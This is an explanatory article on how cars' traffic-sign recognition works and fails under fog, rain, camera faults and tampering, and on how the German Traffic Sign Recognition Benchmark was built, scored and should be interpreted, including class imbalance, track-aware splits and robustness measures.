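# Traffic-sign recognition under fog, rain, camera faults and tampering, and what the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark can show about it

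## How a car reads a traffic sign, and what can go wrong

Traffic-sign recognition in modern cars uses a forward-facing camera to photograph the road and software to find and name the signs in the picture. Cars use the result to show the driver the current speed limit, warn of speeding and set the cruise control. Self-driving vehicles need it to obey traffic laws. The technology is common in Europe because the European Union has required intelligent speed assistance in every new car since 2024, as Auto Express explains in *In-car speed limit warning tech fails to read road signs*.

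Early systems looked for colours, shapes and edge patterns that engineers had chosen by hand. Zhao, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* that these methods coped badly with changes of light and viewpoint, and that neural networks trained on large sets of labelled photographs have since done much better. They also warn that high accuracy on such a set may not carry over to real roads. There, fog may obscure the sign, the camera may be faulty, or someone may have deliberately altered the sign.

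### From the road to the dashboard

When sunlight or the car's headlamps light up a round 50 km/h speed-limit sign, the sign reflects part of that light back through the air to the car's camera, which usually sits behind the windscreen near the rear-view mirror. The lens focuses the light on a sensor, a chip with a grid of light-sensitive cells that each measure the light arriving during a short exposure. In an ordinary colour sensor, each cell has a red, green or blue filter and so measures only one colour. An image processor fills in the other two from neighbouring cells, then adjusts the brightness and suppresses noise. The output is a grid of pixels, each with three numbers.

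The sign takes up very little of the camera's picture. With a focal length of 1,200 pixels (a plausible value for a car camera), a sign 60 cm across spans about 14 pixels at a distance of 50 m and 48 pixels at 15 m. A car at 50 km/h travels between those two points in two and a half seconds, so the software gets a few dozen small pictures of the sign, and the early ones are poor.

Detection means finding a sign in the full picture, usually by drawing a rectangle around it, and classification means deciding which sign the rectangle contains. Some systems do the two jobs separately. *Edge Deployable Lightweight Framework for Real-Time Driver Safety System* (2026) pairs a fast detector from the YOLO family, which processes the whole picture in one pass, with a small network that sorts the cropped sign into one of 35 classes. The argument for separating the jobs is that a single network doing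 both is often faster but less accurate. *Traffic Sign Recognition for Autonomous Driving Using Branched YOLOv2 and Geometric Features* (2026) instead does both at once. This required a new training set, because detection datasets generally lack detailed labels and classification datasets lack the surrounding street. The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a widely used classification dataset from 2011, consists of cropped photographs, so a classifier's score on it doesn't account for signs that a car's detector would miss.

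A car also has more than one chance to read each sign. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) describes a complete system that uses these repeated views. Its detector runs only on every *k*-th video frame to save computing time, and a tracker predicts where each sign will be in the frames between, so that the system can link successive pictures of the same sign. The software discards signs that are still too small, cuts out the rest with a margin of background, and passes them to the classifier. It keeps the last five classifications of each sign and takes the most frequent. If that label has appeared often enough and with a high enough average confidence, the system locks it, and after that only strong contrary evidence can change it.

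Voting of this kind deals well with errors that come and go. If the five readings are 50, 50, 80, 50 and 50, the single 80 disappears. It does nothing for an error that persists through the whole approach: five readings of 80 produce a locked 80, and the lock then makes the mistake harder to correct. (Some commercial cars go further and hold a sign in memory until they have passed it.)

Even when a speed-limit sign is identified correctly, the limit may not apply to the car, because the sign may be for lorries or for an exit lane. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) therefore labels each detected sign with further properties, including whether it is obstructed, whether its content is readable and whether it matters for the car's own path. Other signs, such as the one marking the end of a motorway, change the limit without showing a number.

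Most cars then compare the camera's reading with the limit stored in the navigation map before displaying a limit, according to The Car Expert's *What is Intelligent Speed Assist and can you turn it off?*. Not every system uses a map; Electronic Design's *Mobileye Launches First Camera-Only ISA System to Meet New EU Standards* describes one that works from the camera alone. When the camera and map disagree, the software needs a rule for choosing between them. A car can also display the wrong limit after recognising the sign correctly. *Tesla's Supervised Self-Driving System Often Misreads Speed Limits, Belgian Safety Group Finds* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Claims Journal, describes road tests by the advocacy group Johanna.be in which the car's screen showed that the system had recognised 30 km/h signs, yet it often gave the limit as 50. The report does not establish why, but a test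 of the classifier alone would have counted those signs as correctly read.

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2021/1958* (2021), which sets the technical rules for speed assistance, calls the limit the car arrives at the "perceived speed limit", as distinct from the limit that legally applies. The car must determine the perceived limit no later than two seconds after passing the sign. At 50 km/h, it travels about 28 m in that time.

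### What the classifier computes

Most of these systems classify signs with a convolutional neural network. If the cropped image of a sign is 32 by 32 pixels, with three colour values per pixel, the input is 3,072 numbers. The network turns these into one score for each class of sign.

The network processes the image with filters. A filter is a small grid of weights, commonly three by three. The network lays it over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel value underneath, adds up the products and writes the sum into a new grid. It then moves the filter along by a pixel and repeats. Suppose the image is grey and the filter has −1 in its left column, 0 in the middle and 1 on the right. On an evenly grey patch, the sum is zero. On a patch with a brightness of 20 in the left column and 200 in the right, the sum is 3 × (200 − 20) = 540. This filter picks out vertical edges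 where the image goes from dark on the left to bright on the right.

A layer of the network contains many such filters. The next layer applies its own filters to their outputs, combining edges into curves and curves into shapes such as a red ring or the left half of a digit. A training program sets the weights. It runs labelled photographs through the network and repeatedly shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, until the right class usually gets the highest score.

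A last formula, the softmax, converts the scores into class probabilities. If *z* stands for the scores, the probability of class *c* is

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

If the scores for speed limits of 50, 80 and 60 are 5, 2 and 1, and we ignore the other classes, the probabilities are about 94%, 5% and 2%. The system reports a limit of 50 with 94% confidence.

The 94% depends only on the differences between the scores, so it isn't necessarily the chance that the answer is right. Scores of −5, −8 and −9 give the same 94%, although all three are now low. The probabilities must also add up to one, so the network assigns some probability to "50" and "80" even when the image shows an advertisement or a blank metal disc. Designers can add a class for unknown objects, as Mishra and colleagues do, but the network learns that class from examples too, and no collection of examples contains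 everything that might appear at a roadside.

Training also makes many networks more confident than their accuracy warrants. The usual training error keeps falling as the probability of the correct class rises, even after the network has the right answer. A network that already classifies nearly all its training images correctly can therefore still reduce its error by scaling up its scores. Doubling the three scores above to 10, 4 and 2, for example, keeps their ranking but raises the confidence from 94% to 99.7%.

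Engineers can measure how closely a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy and correct for the difference. A classifier is calibrated if about 90% of the answers it gives with 90% confidence are right, and likewise at other confidence levels. But this calibration holds only for images like those used to check it. An 8 differs from a 3 only by the strokes that close its left side, which on a distant sign amount to a few pixels. If fog or a strip of tape removes those pixels, the network may classify the remaining image as a 3 with high probability.

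### Weather, camera faults and tampering

The path from the sign to the picture gives a convenient way to sort the causes of failure.

Degraded visibility arises before light reaches the lens. Fog scatters light and lowers contrast, rain and snow cover parts of the view, darkness leaves little light to measure, and dirt on the sign hides some of its face. A camera fault is a defect on or behind the lens, such as dirt or a scratch on the glass, dead pixels on the sensor, or an image processor that gets the colours wrong. Tampering is a deliberate physical change to the sign, or to the light falling on it, meant to cause a misreading.

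Some problems do not fit neatly into one category. Rain on the windscreen is best counted as weather because it clears when the weather does, while dirt on the lens stays until someone cleans it and so fits better with camera faults. Motion blur occurs even when the camera works as designed. It is worst in poor light, when the exposure has to be long, so it fits better with darkness than with camera faults.

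Researchers often use a broader word, corruption, for any image degradation that nobody designed to cause an error, such as fog, blur or noise. This includes the effects of weather and most camera faults. Corruption differs from tampering in intent, which affects how to test for it. A tester can sample typical fog to estimate how often the classifier fails, because fog isn't chosen to exploit a particular network's weaknesses. An attacker may search for the one change that works, so an average over typical changes gives little reassurance about tampering.

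The extreme case is an adversarial example, an input computed so that a model gets it wrong while a person would still get it right. Training adjusts a model's weights, but this computation keeps them fixed and adjusts the image's pixels step by step to raise the score of a wrong class. Adversarial examples overlap only partly with tampering. Spray-painting a sign is tampering but involves no such computation, while a researcher can create an adversarial example by altering an image file without touching a sign. Printing a computed pattern and sticking it on a real sign is both. Tampering with training data, called data poisoning, is different because it corrupts the model before the car encounters the sign.

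The EU rules on speed assistance make similar distinctions, mostly to exclude these cases. The European Commission requires a correct reading at least when the sign has no significant damage (including vandalism), nothing covers it, the view is clear for at least one second, the sun is not blinding and no fog, heavy rain or snow affects visibility. The car must show a failure warning once it detects that a sensor is obscured, unless the cause is temporary, such as sun glare. The rules include a general clause on designing the system to minimise errors under real driving conditions, but they set no pass mark for reading a sign in fog or under a sticker.

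### What a misreading does

How much harm follows depends on what the car does with the number.

In a car that only informs or warns, a wrong reading affects the driving only through the driver's response. If the system reads a 50 sign as a 30, a driver at a steady 50 km/h gets a flashing symbol and, after about three seconds, a sound or a push from the pedal. If it reads a 30 sign as a 50, the same driver gets no warning, and someone who missed the sign has nothing to correct the mistake. False warnings are easy to notice, but they are annoying. Drivers who get too many switch the function off, an engineer at the British research centre Thatcham Research told Auto Express.

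Other cars limit their own speed. Under the EU rules, a speed control function holds the car at or below the perceived limit by cutting engine power, and in cars and vans it may also brake. It may slow the vehicle at up to 3 m/s². A car travelling at 120 km/h that misapplies a 60 km/h sign from an exit lane could lose half its speed in under six seconds, with traffic behind it. The driver can override the system by pressing the accelerator harder, but has to notice the error first. A reading that is too high has less effect, because the system only caps the speed and the driver still controls it below that cap.

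Intelligent adaptive cruise control can remove that protection. Euro NCAP, which rates the safety of new cars, describes it in the *Safe Driving Vehicle Assistance Protocol* (2025) as cruise control that takes its set speed from the recognised limit, with or without the driver's confirmation. When the new limit is higher and traffic allows, the car speeds up. Without confirmation, it does so even if it has misread a 30 sign as an 80.

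*Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (Dong, Cappuccio and colleagues, 2023) describes the industry's scale of driving automation, from level 0 (none) to level 5 (full). For sign reading, the important boundary is between levels 2 and 3. At level 2 the car may steer, brake and accelerate together, but under *UN Regulation No 171* (UNECE, 2024) the driver remains responsible and must supervise throughout. From level 3 upwards, the system may let the driver disengage within the conditions it was designed for. A level 3 car can alert the driver to take over, but a confident misreading triggers no alert because the system detects no fault.

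In a fully automated car, no person checks the camera's reading of a sign. If the car misses a stop sign, it can drive into a junction without stopping, and if it detects one that isn't there, it can brake on an open road, unless the map or another sensor contradicts the camera. In June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving, which require these cars to drive at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must also show in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads that their cars obey traffic rules, according to UN News, in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026).

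## The German benchmark: how it was made and what its scores mean

GTSRB began as a competition. Until then, research groups had tested their classifiers on their own photographs, which they seldom published. One study reported 97% on six classes and another 92.4% on 1,233 images of speed-limit signs, but nobody could tell which method was better. *The German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark* (2011), by Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, introduced a large public dataset and a contest at IJCNN 2011, a conference on neural networks. Three of the four organisers worked at the Institut für Neuroinformatik (INI) in Bochum, whose website hosts the results.

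### From ten hours of video to 51,840 images

The organisers recorded about ten hours of daytime video on different types of German road in March, October and November 2010. They used one camera with automatic exposure, which took 25 pictures a second at 1,360 by 1,024 pixels. Annotators then marked the signs in the video and named each one's class. This produced 144,769 labelled images of 2,416 physical signs in 70 classes, according to *Man vs. Computer* (Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues, 2012), the organisers' full account of the dataset and the final.

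A track is the series of images of one physical sign taken as the car approaches it. Tracks ranged from about five images to about 250, depending largely on the car's speed. The organisers discarded every track with fewer than 30 images and then every class with fewer than nine tracks. From each longer track they kept 30 evenly spaced images. This left 51,840 images of 1,728 signs in 43 classes.

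Without the cap of 30 images per sign, a car slowly approaching a junction would have added many near-identical images of one stop sign to the dataset. Classes common in slow traffic, such as stop signs and low speed limits, would have seemed more frequent than they are. But keeping only one image per sign would have lost variety, because a sign's appearance changes a lot during the approach. From far away it covers only a few pixels, and up close the car's motion may blur it.

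The other two filters removed cases that matter for safety claims. One dropped tracks of fewer than 30 images. At 25 images a second, such a track covers less than 1.2 seconds, so a sign that appears late from behind a lorry is likely to be missing. The other dropped 27 of the 70 classes because the car passed too few examples of them.

Each remaining image is a crop with a margin of about 10% around the sign. The signs are 15 to 222 pixels across, and small ones are much more common than large ones. According to INI's *Dataset* page, the annotation files give the size of the image, the position of the sign within it and, for training images, the class. They don't record the weather or the light, so you can't tell from the annotations alone how well a classifier did in the rain.

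The organisers then divided the tracks at random into three sets with about 50%, 25% and 25% of the images. They kept the class proportions the same in each set and put all 30 images of a sign in the same set. For the online round in January 2011, they used the largest set for training and one of the smaller sets for testing. They kept the third set secret until the final in August.

### Two training sets in circulation

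For the final, the organisers merged the two sets from the online round into a training set of 39,209 images. INI announced in July 2011 that this was the official training set for the final and for any later evaluation. The final test set has 12,630 images. (The two add up to 51,839, one fewer than the organisers' total.)

The smaller training set from the online round, with 26,640 images, is still in use. A copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, pairs it with the final test set. The widely used software library PyTorch may do the same. Its loading function downloads a file called "GTSRB-Training_fixed.zip" (*Source code for torchvision.datasets.gtsrb*). The name suggests the archive from the online round, whose annotations the organisers corrected in January 2011. The winners' paper, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and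 Schmidhuber, 2012), also mixes the two rounds, giving the image counts of the online round next to the error rate from the final.

The smaller training set has 888 signs instead of 1,307, and about five instead of seven in each of the rarest classes. If a model trained on it scores half a point below one trained on the full set, the difference may come from the data rather than the network's design.

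Researchers also change the images. *MicronNet* resizes them all to 48 by 48 pixels, as the 2011 winners did, which still allows a fair comparison. *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* (2017) instead removes every image smaller than 32 by 32 pixels. If those included test images, its scores leave out many of the hardest cases, because every method in the 2011 final did worst on the smallest signs.

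### The 2011 final

More than 20 teams entered the online round. They had three days to classify the test images and could see their scores immediately on a public leaderboard. Some teams submitted results repeatedly, apparently adjusting their settings each time, until the organisers limited everyone to ten submissions. Settings chosen this way may suit the test images without being any better for new ones, a problem called overfitting to the test set. The final prevented this by giving each team only one submission on unseen images. The organisers handed these out at the conference on 2 August 2011, and teams had about 80 minutes to classify them.

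The official score is the correct classification rate, the share of test images given the right class. The team from IDSIA, a Swiss AI research institute, won with 99.46%, or 68 errors. Its entry averaged the class probabilities from a committee of 25 convolutional neural networks. The team prepared the training images in five ways, four of them contrast adjustments, and trained five networks on each version. *MicronNet* (2018) lists 98.5% for what appears to be a single network of this kind, so averaging removed well over half of the errors.

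Sermanet and LeCun of New York University scored 98.31% with a multi-scale network, which passes the outputs of both its early layers and its last layer to the final classification step so that it can use fine details and overall shape together. A random forest, in which 500 decision trees vote on the class, scored 96.14%. The organisers' baseline scored 95.68% by drawing straight boundaries between classes based on measurements of edge direction, a method that needs far less computation than a committee of networks.

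The organisers also tested people. Thirty-two people each classified about 400 randomly chosen images, together covering every test image once, and scored 98.84% on average. The screen showed each image at its original size, enlarged, and enlarged with more contrast, and the person clicked one of 43 buttons. To get one person's score on the whole test set, the organisers gave eight people the same 500 images from outside it and chose the person who did best. That person then classified all 12,630 test images over several sessions and scored 99.22%.

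(An earlier human test, for the online round, was less careful. The program jumped to the next image after every click, so an accidental double-click counted as an error. The printed score of 99.81% also looks like a misprint for 98.81%, because the table ranks it below a network with 98.97%.)

Cireşan and colleagues say that humans made twice as many errors as their committee, which is right for the average person (about 147 errors to the committee's 68). The best person made about 98, or 1.4 times as many as the committee. Stallkamp and colleagues compared the best person with the committee by McNemar's test, which counts only the images that one got right and the other got wrong. If the two were equally good, the probability of so uneven a split would be 1.4%, which would usually count as good evidence of a real difference. But the test assumes that the images are independent, which isn't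 true of 30 images of the same sign.

### Which signs caused the errors

The organisers also scored six groups of similar signs. Derestriction signs mark the end of a limit or a ban, and unique signs, such as the stop sign, have an unmistakable design. The figures are percentages of images classified correctly.

| Group | Committee of networks | Best person | Average person | Multi-scale network | Random forest |
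|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed limits | 99.47 | 98.32 | 97.63 | 98.61 | 95.95 |
| Other prohibitions | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.93 | 99.87 | 99.13 |
| Derestriction | 99.72 | 98.89 | 98.89 | 94.44 | 87.50 |
| Mandatory | 99.89 | 100.00 | 99.72 | 97.18 | 99.27 |
| Danger | 99.07 | 99.21 | 98.67 | 98.03 | 92.08 |
| Unique | 99.22 | 100.00 | 100.00 | 98.63 | 98.73 |
| All signs | 99.46 | 99.22 | 98.84 | 98.31 | 96.14 |

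The committee beat the best person overall only because it made fewer errors on speed-limit signs. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), which used only GTSRB's eight speed-limit classes, counts 4,170 test images in them, a third of the test set. The committee therefore made about 22 errors on speed-limit signs, and the best person made about 70. On the other two thirds of the test set, the committee made about 46 errors and the best person about 28.

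People misread speed limits mainly when the image was too small to tell the digits apart. The best person made no errors on signs larger than 45 pixels. With the camera from the example in the previous section, a 60 cm sign reaches that size at 16 m. A driver who can't read the number from far away will usually read it a moment later, but people in the test got no second look. So the result that networks beat humans applies to isolated crops, many of them very small.

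The algorithms' accuracy fell again on the largest images. Stallkamp and colleagues suggest this is due to motion blur and ghosting, where a sign appears twice with a slight shift. They also point out that the dataset has few large images, so one badly misread track can lower the score for that size.

The same caution applies to scores for small groups of signs. The percentages for derestriction signs all correspond to whole numbers of errors out of 360 images, which would be 12 physical signs with 30 images each. The multi-scale network's score of 94.44% would then mean 20 errors, which could all come from one sign.

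Most confusions were between signs in the same group. The methods usually got a sign's outline right but its number or symbol wrong. People mixed up the exclamation mark for general danger with the traffic-light symbol, and the winding-road symbol with the leaping deer. The baseline method, by contrast, tended to label any round sign as a speed limit, which the organisers attribute to the large share of speed limits in the training data.

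One physical sign caused more than 15% of the committee's 68 errors, or at least 11. It was a priority-road sign, a yellow diamond with a white border, and the camera had overexposed it. In about half of its 30 images the yellow centre had mostly washed out, and the committee misclassified those. People generally have no trouble with this sign because its shape is unique, but the committee apparently needed the colour as well. If the bad images were consecutive, a system that votes over the last five readings, like the one Mishra and colleagues built, could have made the same mistake.

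The committee's confidence was usually low when it was wrong, and in over 80% of its errors the correct class came second. Cireşan and colleagues calculated that leaving the 1% of images with the lowest confidence unclassified would have cut the error rate from 0.54% to 0.24%. Getting down to a single error would have meant leaving out 6.67%, or about 840 images. These figures are somewhat optimistic because the confidence thresholds come from the test results, whereas a manufacturer would have to fix the threshold before knowing which answers were wrong.

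### Scores since 2011

The highest score on INI's *Results* page is 99.71%, from a team in Seville. The team's network includes three spatial transformers, which learn to shift, turn and rescale an image before the network classifies it. The best result compared in *MicronNet* is also 99.7%.

INI stopped accepting submissions in April 2019, so the leaderboard can't show later progress. Researchers can still calculate their own scores because the organisers published the test labels in August 2011. But public labels also bring back the problem of the online round, because anyone can try any number of versions of a network on the test set and report the best.

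Scores on the benchmark have little room left to improve. A score of 99.71% means about 37 errors, 31 fewer than the 2011 winner made. That reduction represents eight years of progress on the leaderboard and is about the size of one track, the set of 30 images showing a single sign, although the corrected images may come from several signs.

In *Detection of Traffic Signs in Real-World Images* (2013), the benchmark's organisers, Houben, Stallkamp and colleagues, wrote that one might regard sign classification as solved, provided that detection was optimal. That condition matters because the winning committee used the hand-checked position of the sign in each image to cut away the margin, and the organisers attribute two of its errors to boxes that weren't centred on the sign. A detector in a moving car will draw many off-centre boxes. GTSRB also provides little evidence about rare signs,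 for reasons that the overall score hides.

### Common signs and rare signs

The classes in GTSRB differ greatly in size, which is called class imbalance. The smallest classes each have nine signs, the minimum the organisers allowed, and 270 images, of which 210 are for training and 60 for testing. The largest has 100 signs, with 2,250 training images and 750 test images.

A classifier that gets every image of one of the smallest classes wrong and everything else right scores

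$$\frac{12{,}630 - 60}{12{,}630} \approx 99.52\%.$$

This is higher than the winning score of 2011, from a classifier that cannot recognise one kind of sign at all.

The average of per-class accuracies would expose it. Let *K* be the number of classes, *N* the number of test images, *n* the number of test images in class *c*, and *a* the share of those that the classifier gets right. The official score and the per-class average are

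$$\text{official} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K} n_c a_c, \qquad \text{per-class average} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{c=1}^{K} a_c.$$

The official score weights each class by its number of images, while the per-class average gives all 43 classes the same weight. The classifier that fails on one class has a per-class average of 42/43, or 97.7%. Another classifier that also made 60 errors, all among the 750 images of the largest class, would have the same official score of 99.52% but a per-class average of 99.8%.

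The organisers knew about the imbalance when they chose the official score. Stallkamp and colleagues argue that counting all errors equally reflects the equal importance of every sign, however often it appears. This is true of physical signs by the road, because each one in the test set contributes exactly 30 images and so has the same influence on the score. But types of sign, such as "no entry" or "speed limit 20", are not weighted equally, and the largest class counts 12.5 times as much as the smallest.

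The official score estimates how often a classifier errs on a road with the same mix of signs as the test set. The per-class average better shows whether the classifier can recognise every type of sign. Neither score accounts for the harm an error could cause, so reading a 30 limit as an 80 counts the same as confusing a deer warning with a winding-road warning.

*Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023) uses a third measure, the macro F1 score, because the test set is imbalanced. For each class, F1 is 2*qr*/(*q* + *r*), where *r* is the share of the class's images that the classifier finds and *q* is the share of its answers for that class that are right. The macro score is the average of F1 over all classes. Labelling half of the other round signs as speed limits therefore lowers the score, even if the classifier finds every speed limit.

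The per-class average also has a weakness, because a single sign in a small class can change it a lot. The smallest classes have only two signs each in the test set. If a classifier misreads all 30 images of one of those signs, its per-class average drops by 1.2 percentage points, while its official score drops by 0.24 points. One faded sign could therefore account for much of the difference between two classifiers. It is safer to publish both scores, along with the number of physical signs in each class.

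### What reweighting and resampling can repair

Imbalance also affects training. Suppose an image is so blurred that it fits "20" and "50" equally well. If the training set has 210 images of "20" and 2,250 of "50", a network that has learned these frequencies will give "50" a probability of about 91%. For "20" to get the higher probability, the image has to fit it more than ten times as well as it fits "50".

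Reweighting corrects this by making errors on rare classes count for more during training. A common choice is to multiply the error on each image by

$$w_c = \frac{N_{\text{train}}}{K \, m_c},$$

where *m* is the number of training images in class *c*. With 39,209 training images, the weight is about 4.3 for the smallest classes and 0.41 for the largest. Each class then has the same total influence, and the blurred image gets about 50% for each answer.

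Resampling changes the training set instead. *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* used 400 training images per class, adding altered copies to classes with fewer and randomly discarding images from classes with more, including about four fifths of the largest class. The validation and test images kept their original proportions, which is right if the results are to represent real roads.

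Other researchers only add images. *Building Robust Deep Neural Networks for Road Sign Detection* brought the small classes up to the average class size, and *DARTS* (2018) brought every class up to 2,000 images, or 86,000 in all. The methods used in *DARTS* included changing the perspective and mirroring. A mirrored "no entry" sign is still a "no entry" sign, and a mirrored "turn right" becomes "turn left", which gives one class new examples from the physical signs of another. Mirroring doesn't work for a speed limit, because the result is a sign that doesn't exist. *MicronNet* also rotated, shifted, sharpened and blurred images and changed their colours.

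These methods can stop a network from favouring classes merely because they are common. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful each error is. On a road where "50" signs are ten times as common as "20" signs, a balanced classifier will misread more blurred 50 signs and will probably make more errors overall. But it will also miss fewer 20 limits, which matters because a car that misreads a 20 as a 50 will not warn its driver of the lower limit.

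Reweighting doesn't add new signs, however. If a class has seven training signs, 2,000 altered copies still show the same seven signs, each about 285 times, against the same seven backgrounds. The network may learn those backgrounds along with the class. Rotation imitates a tilted sign well enough, but it can't supply an eighth sign with faded paint or one in front of a red brick wall. These methods also leave the test set unchanged, with only two signs in that class, and adding more would require more driving and more photographs.

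Random forests may cope better with class imbalance. The organisers found that the forest was not prone to mistaking other round signs for speed limits. They attribute this to the random sample of training data each tree receives, which they say can have very different class proportions from the full set. This explanation is doubtful, because a random sample of tens of thousands of images will have almost the same proportions as the full set. The cause probably lies elsewhere in the method.

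### How much evidence 12,630 images provide

The test set has 30 images per track, so its 12,630 images show only 421 physical signs. If a classifier labels one image of a sign correctly, it will probably label the next one correctly too, because the sign is the same and the light has hardly changed. The second image therefore adds much less evidence than an image of a different sign would.

The simplest way to see the effect is to imagine a classifier that makes no errors. Its true error rate may still be above zero, because it may have been lucky. If the true rate is *p*, the probability of *n* independent successes in a row is (1 − *p*) to the power of *n*. The highest rate that is still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

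$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

For small error rates this is close to 3/*n*. The table shows what a perfect result would prove, depending on whether one counts images or signs.

| Part of the test set | Images | Upper bound if images were independent | Signs | Upper bound counting signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All classes | 12,630 | 0.02% | 421 | 0.7% |
| Largest class | 750 | 0.4% | 25 | 11% |
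| Smallest classes | 60 | 4.9% | 2 | 78% |

If a class has only two test signs, a classifier that fails on three signs in four could still get a perfect score for that class. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate for one class is below 1%, a tester would need to test 299 different signs of that class and find no errors. The GTSRB test set has 421 signs across all 43 classes.

Counting only signs is too pessimistic if the images of a track differ enough to fail separately. The overexposed priority-road sign is an example, as the committee got about half of its images right. Statisticians describe such cases with a correlation *ρ* between the results for two images of the same sign. With 30 images per sign, the effective number of independent images is

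$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{12{,}630}{1 + 29\rho}.$$

The formula gives the full 12,630 images if *ρ* is 0, 421 if it is 1, and about 1,300 if it is 0.3, a value chosen only for illustration. An error rate of 0.54% measured on 1,300 independent images has a margin of about 0.4 percentage points either way, which is larger than the 0.25-point gap between the 2011 winner and the top of the leaderboard. Comparing two classifiers on the same images is more precise than this margin suggests, because both are tested on the same difficult signs, but such a small gap is still weak evidence that one is better.

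The actual correlation is hard to calculate from the published files. The organisers shuffled the test images so that nobody could work out the class of one image from others in its track, and the test set doesn't record which images belong together. A researcher who wants results for each physical sign has to regroup the images first.

Even 421 may be too generous. The calculation assumes that the test signs are a random sample of the signs a car will meet, but the test signs come from about ten hours of driving with one camera. Many of them share a road, a day and the same light, so low sun that spoiled the image of one sign may well have spoiled the next.

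### Why the split has to respect tracks

Dependence between images is a bigger problem when images of the same sign end up in both the training set and the test set. At 50 km/h, a car moves about 56 cm between two consecutive video frames, so a sign 20 m away grows by about 3% in the picture and little else changes.

Suppose that a researcher pools all GTSRB images and assigns 75% to training and 25% to testing at random, ignoring tracks. For a typical test image, about 22 of the other 29 images of the same sign are now in the training set. If the image comes from the middle of its track, the chance that at least one of its two direct neighbours is there is

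$$1 - 0.25^2 \approx 94\%.$$

A classifier can score very well on such a test by memorising the training images. The nearest-neighbour method compares a new image with every training image and copies the label of the most similar one. Stallkamp and colleagues found that this method got only about 74% right in the online round, where the organisers had kept tracks together. After a random split, the most similar training image would usually be another picture of the same physical sign, with the correct label. The score would rise sharply, but the method would be no better at recognising a sign it had never seen. Neural networks can also raise their scores this way, by learning a particular scratch on a sign or the tree behind it.

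The official test set avoids this problem, but researchers can reintroduce it when they set aside part of the training data to choose between designs or decide when to stop training. If they pick those images at random, the accuracy on them will be too high and may keep rising while the network is only memorising signs. The final test score will still be unbiased, but the chosen design may be poor. The training files group the images by track, so researchers can easily keep all images of a sign on the same side of the split.

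Some older results may have this flaw. Stallkamp and colleagues mention a study that reported 95.5% on about 36,000 images of Spanish signs in 193 classes. Its random split preserved the class proportions, but Stallkamp's team could not establish whether it had kept images of the same sign together.

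## What it means for a classifier to be robust, and how it is measured

To measure a classifier's robustness, a tester alters the photographs in a test set such as GTSRB's and records whether the classifier still labels them correctly. The tester has to choose which alterations to make, how strong they may be, and how to score an image that the classifier labels correctly under some alterations but not others. The scoring choice alone can change the result by tens of percentage points.

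### Three measures

The simplest measure is average accuracy over corrupted copies of the test set. The tester applies each of *M* variations, such as fog at five strengths, to each of *N* images and calculates the share of all the resulting pictures that the classifier gets right. If *f*(*x*) is the classifier's answer for image *x*, *y* is the correct class and *t* is a variation, then

$$A = \frac{1}{NM}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t}\mathbf{1}\left[f(t(x_i)) = y_i\right],$$

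where the bracket counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

Berghoff, Bielik and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness testing of AI systems*, used a stricter measure, the robustness score. This is the share of correctly classified images that stay correct under every tested variation of a given kind:

$$R = \frac{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(t(x_i)) = y_i \text{ for every tested } t\}}{\#\{i : f(x_i) = y_i\}}.$$

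*R* excludes images that the classifier misreads before they are altered. Multiplying *R* by the accuracy on unaltered images gives the share of the whole test set that the classifier reads correctly both before and after alteration.

Both measures cover only the variations that someone tried. Certified robustness is a mathematical guarantee that no change within a stated limit alters the model's answer for a given image. If *S*(*x*) contains every picture that the limit allows, the guarantee is

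$$f(x') = f(x) \quad \text{for every } x' \in S(x).$$

The set of possible changes to an image may be infinite, as with all rotations between −15 and 15 degrees, so guaranteeing a correct classification under every change requires a proof about the network itself. Researchers can report the share of images that are correctly classified and have such a proof alongside the robustness score.

A toy example shows how the measures differ. Suppose a classifier reads 100 upright signs correctly. A tester then rotates every sign to eight angles, and the classifier misreads two signs at each angle, a different two each time. It gets 16 of the 800 pictures wrong, so its average accuracy is 98%. But it misreads 16 of the 100 signs at some angle, so its robustness score is 84%. If it had misread the same two signs at every angle, both figures would be 98%.

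Suppose three more signs would fail at angles between the eight that the tester tried, and the available method of proof succeeds for only 70 signs. The true share of signs that withstand every rotation is then 81%. The robustness score of 84% overestimates this share because the tester missed those three failures. The certified share of 70% underestimates it because some signs withstand every rotation even though the method cannot prove that they do.

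A certificate also guarantees only that the answer is stable, so a network that reads a 30 sign as an 80 can have a valid certificate for that answer. According to *Understanding ReLU Network Robustness Through Test Set Certification Performance* (2024), the relationship between certified robustness and correctness remains unclear.

### Average case or worst case

Average accuracy is a suitable measure of robustness to natural causes such as weather. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) defines corruption robustness as the expected accuracy when corruptions occur about as often as they do in the real world. Those frequencies are hard to obtain, and the paper's test, ImageNet-C, gives equal weight to 15 corruptions of everyday photographs, each at five strengths, so dense fog counts as much as thin mist. *From Snow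 to Rain* (2026) applies a similar design to traffic signs, with 3,334 test images at each of five strengths of snow and of rain.

A classifier's average score depends on which corruptions the test includes. If a classifier scores 60% under each of three similar kinds of noise and 90% in fog, its average is 67.5%. With only one of the noises in the test, the average would be 75%. *Using the Overlapping Score to Improve Corruption Benchmarks* (2021) proposes a way to check whether two corruptions overlap, meaning that networks that perform well under one also tend to perform well under the other. A benchmark full of overlapping corruptions counts the same weakness several times.

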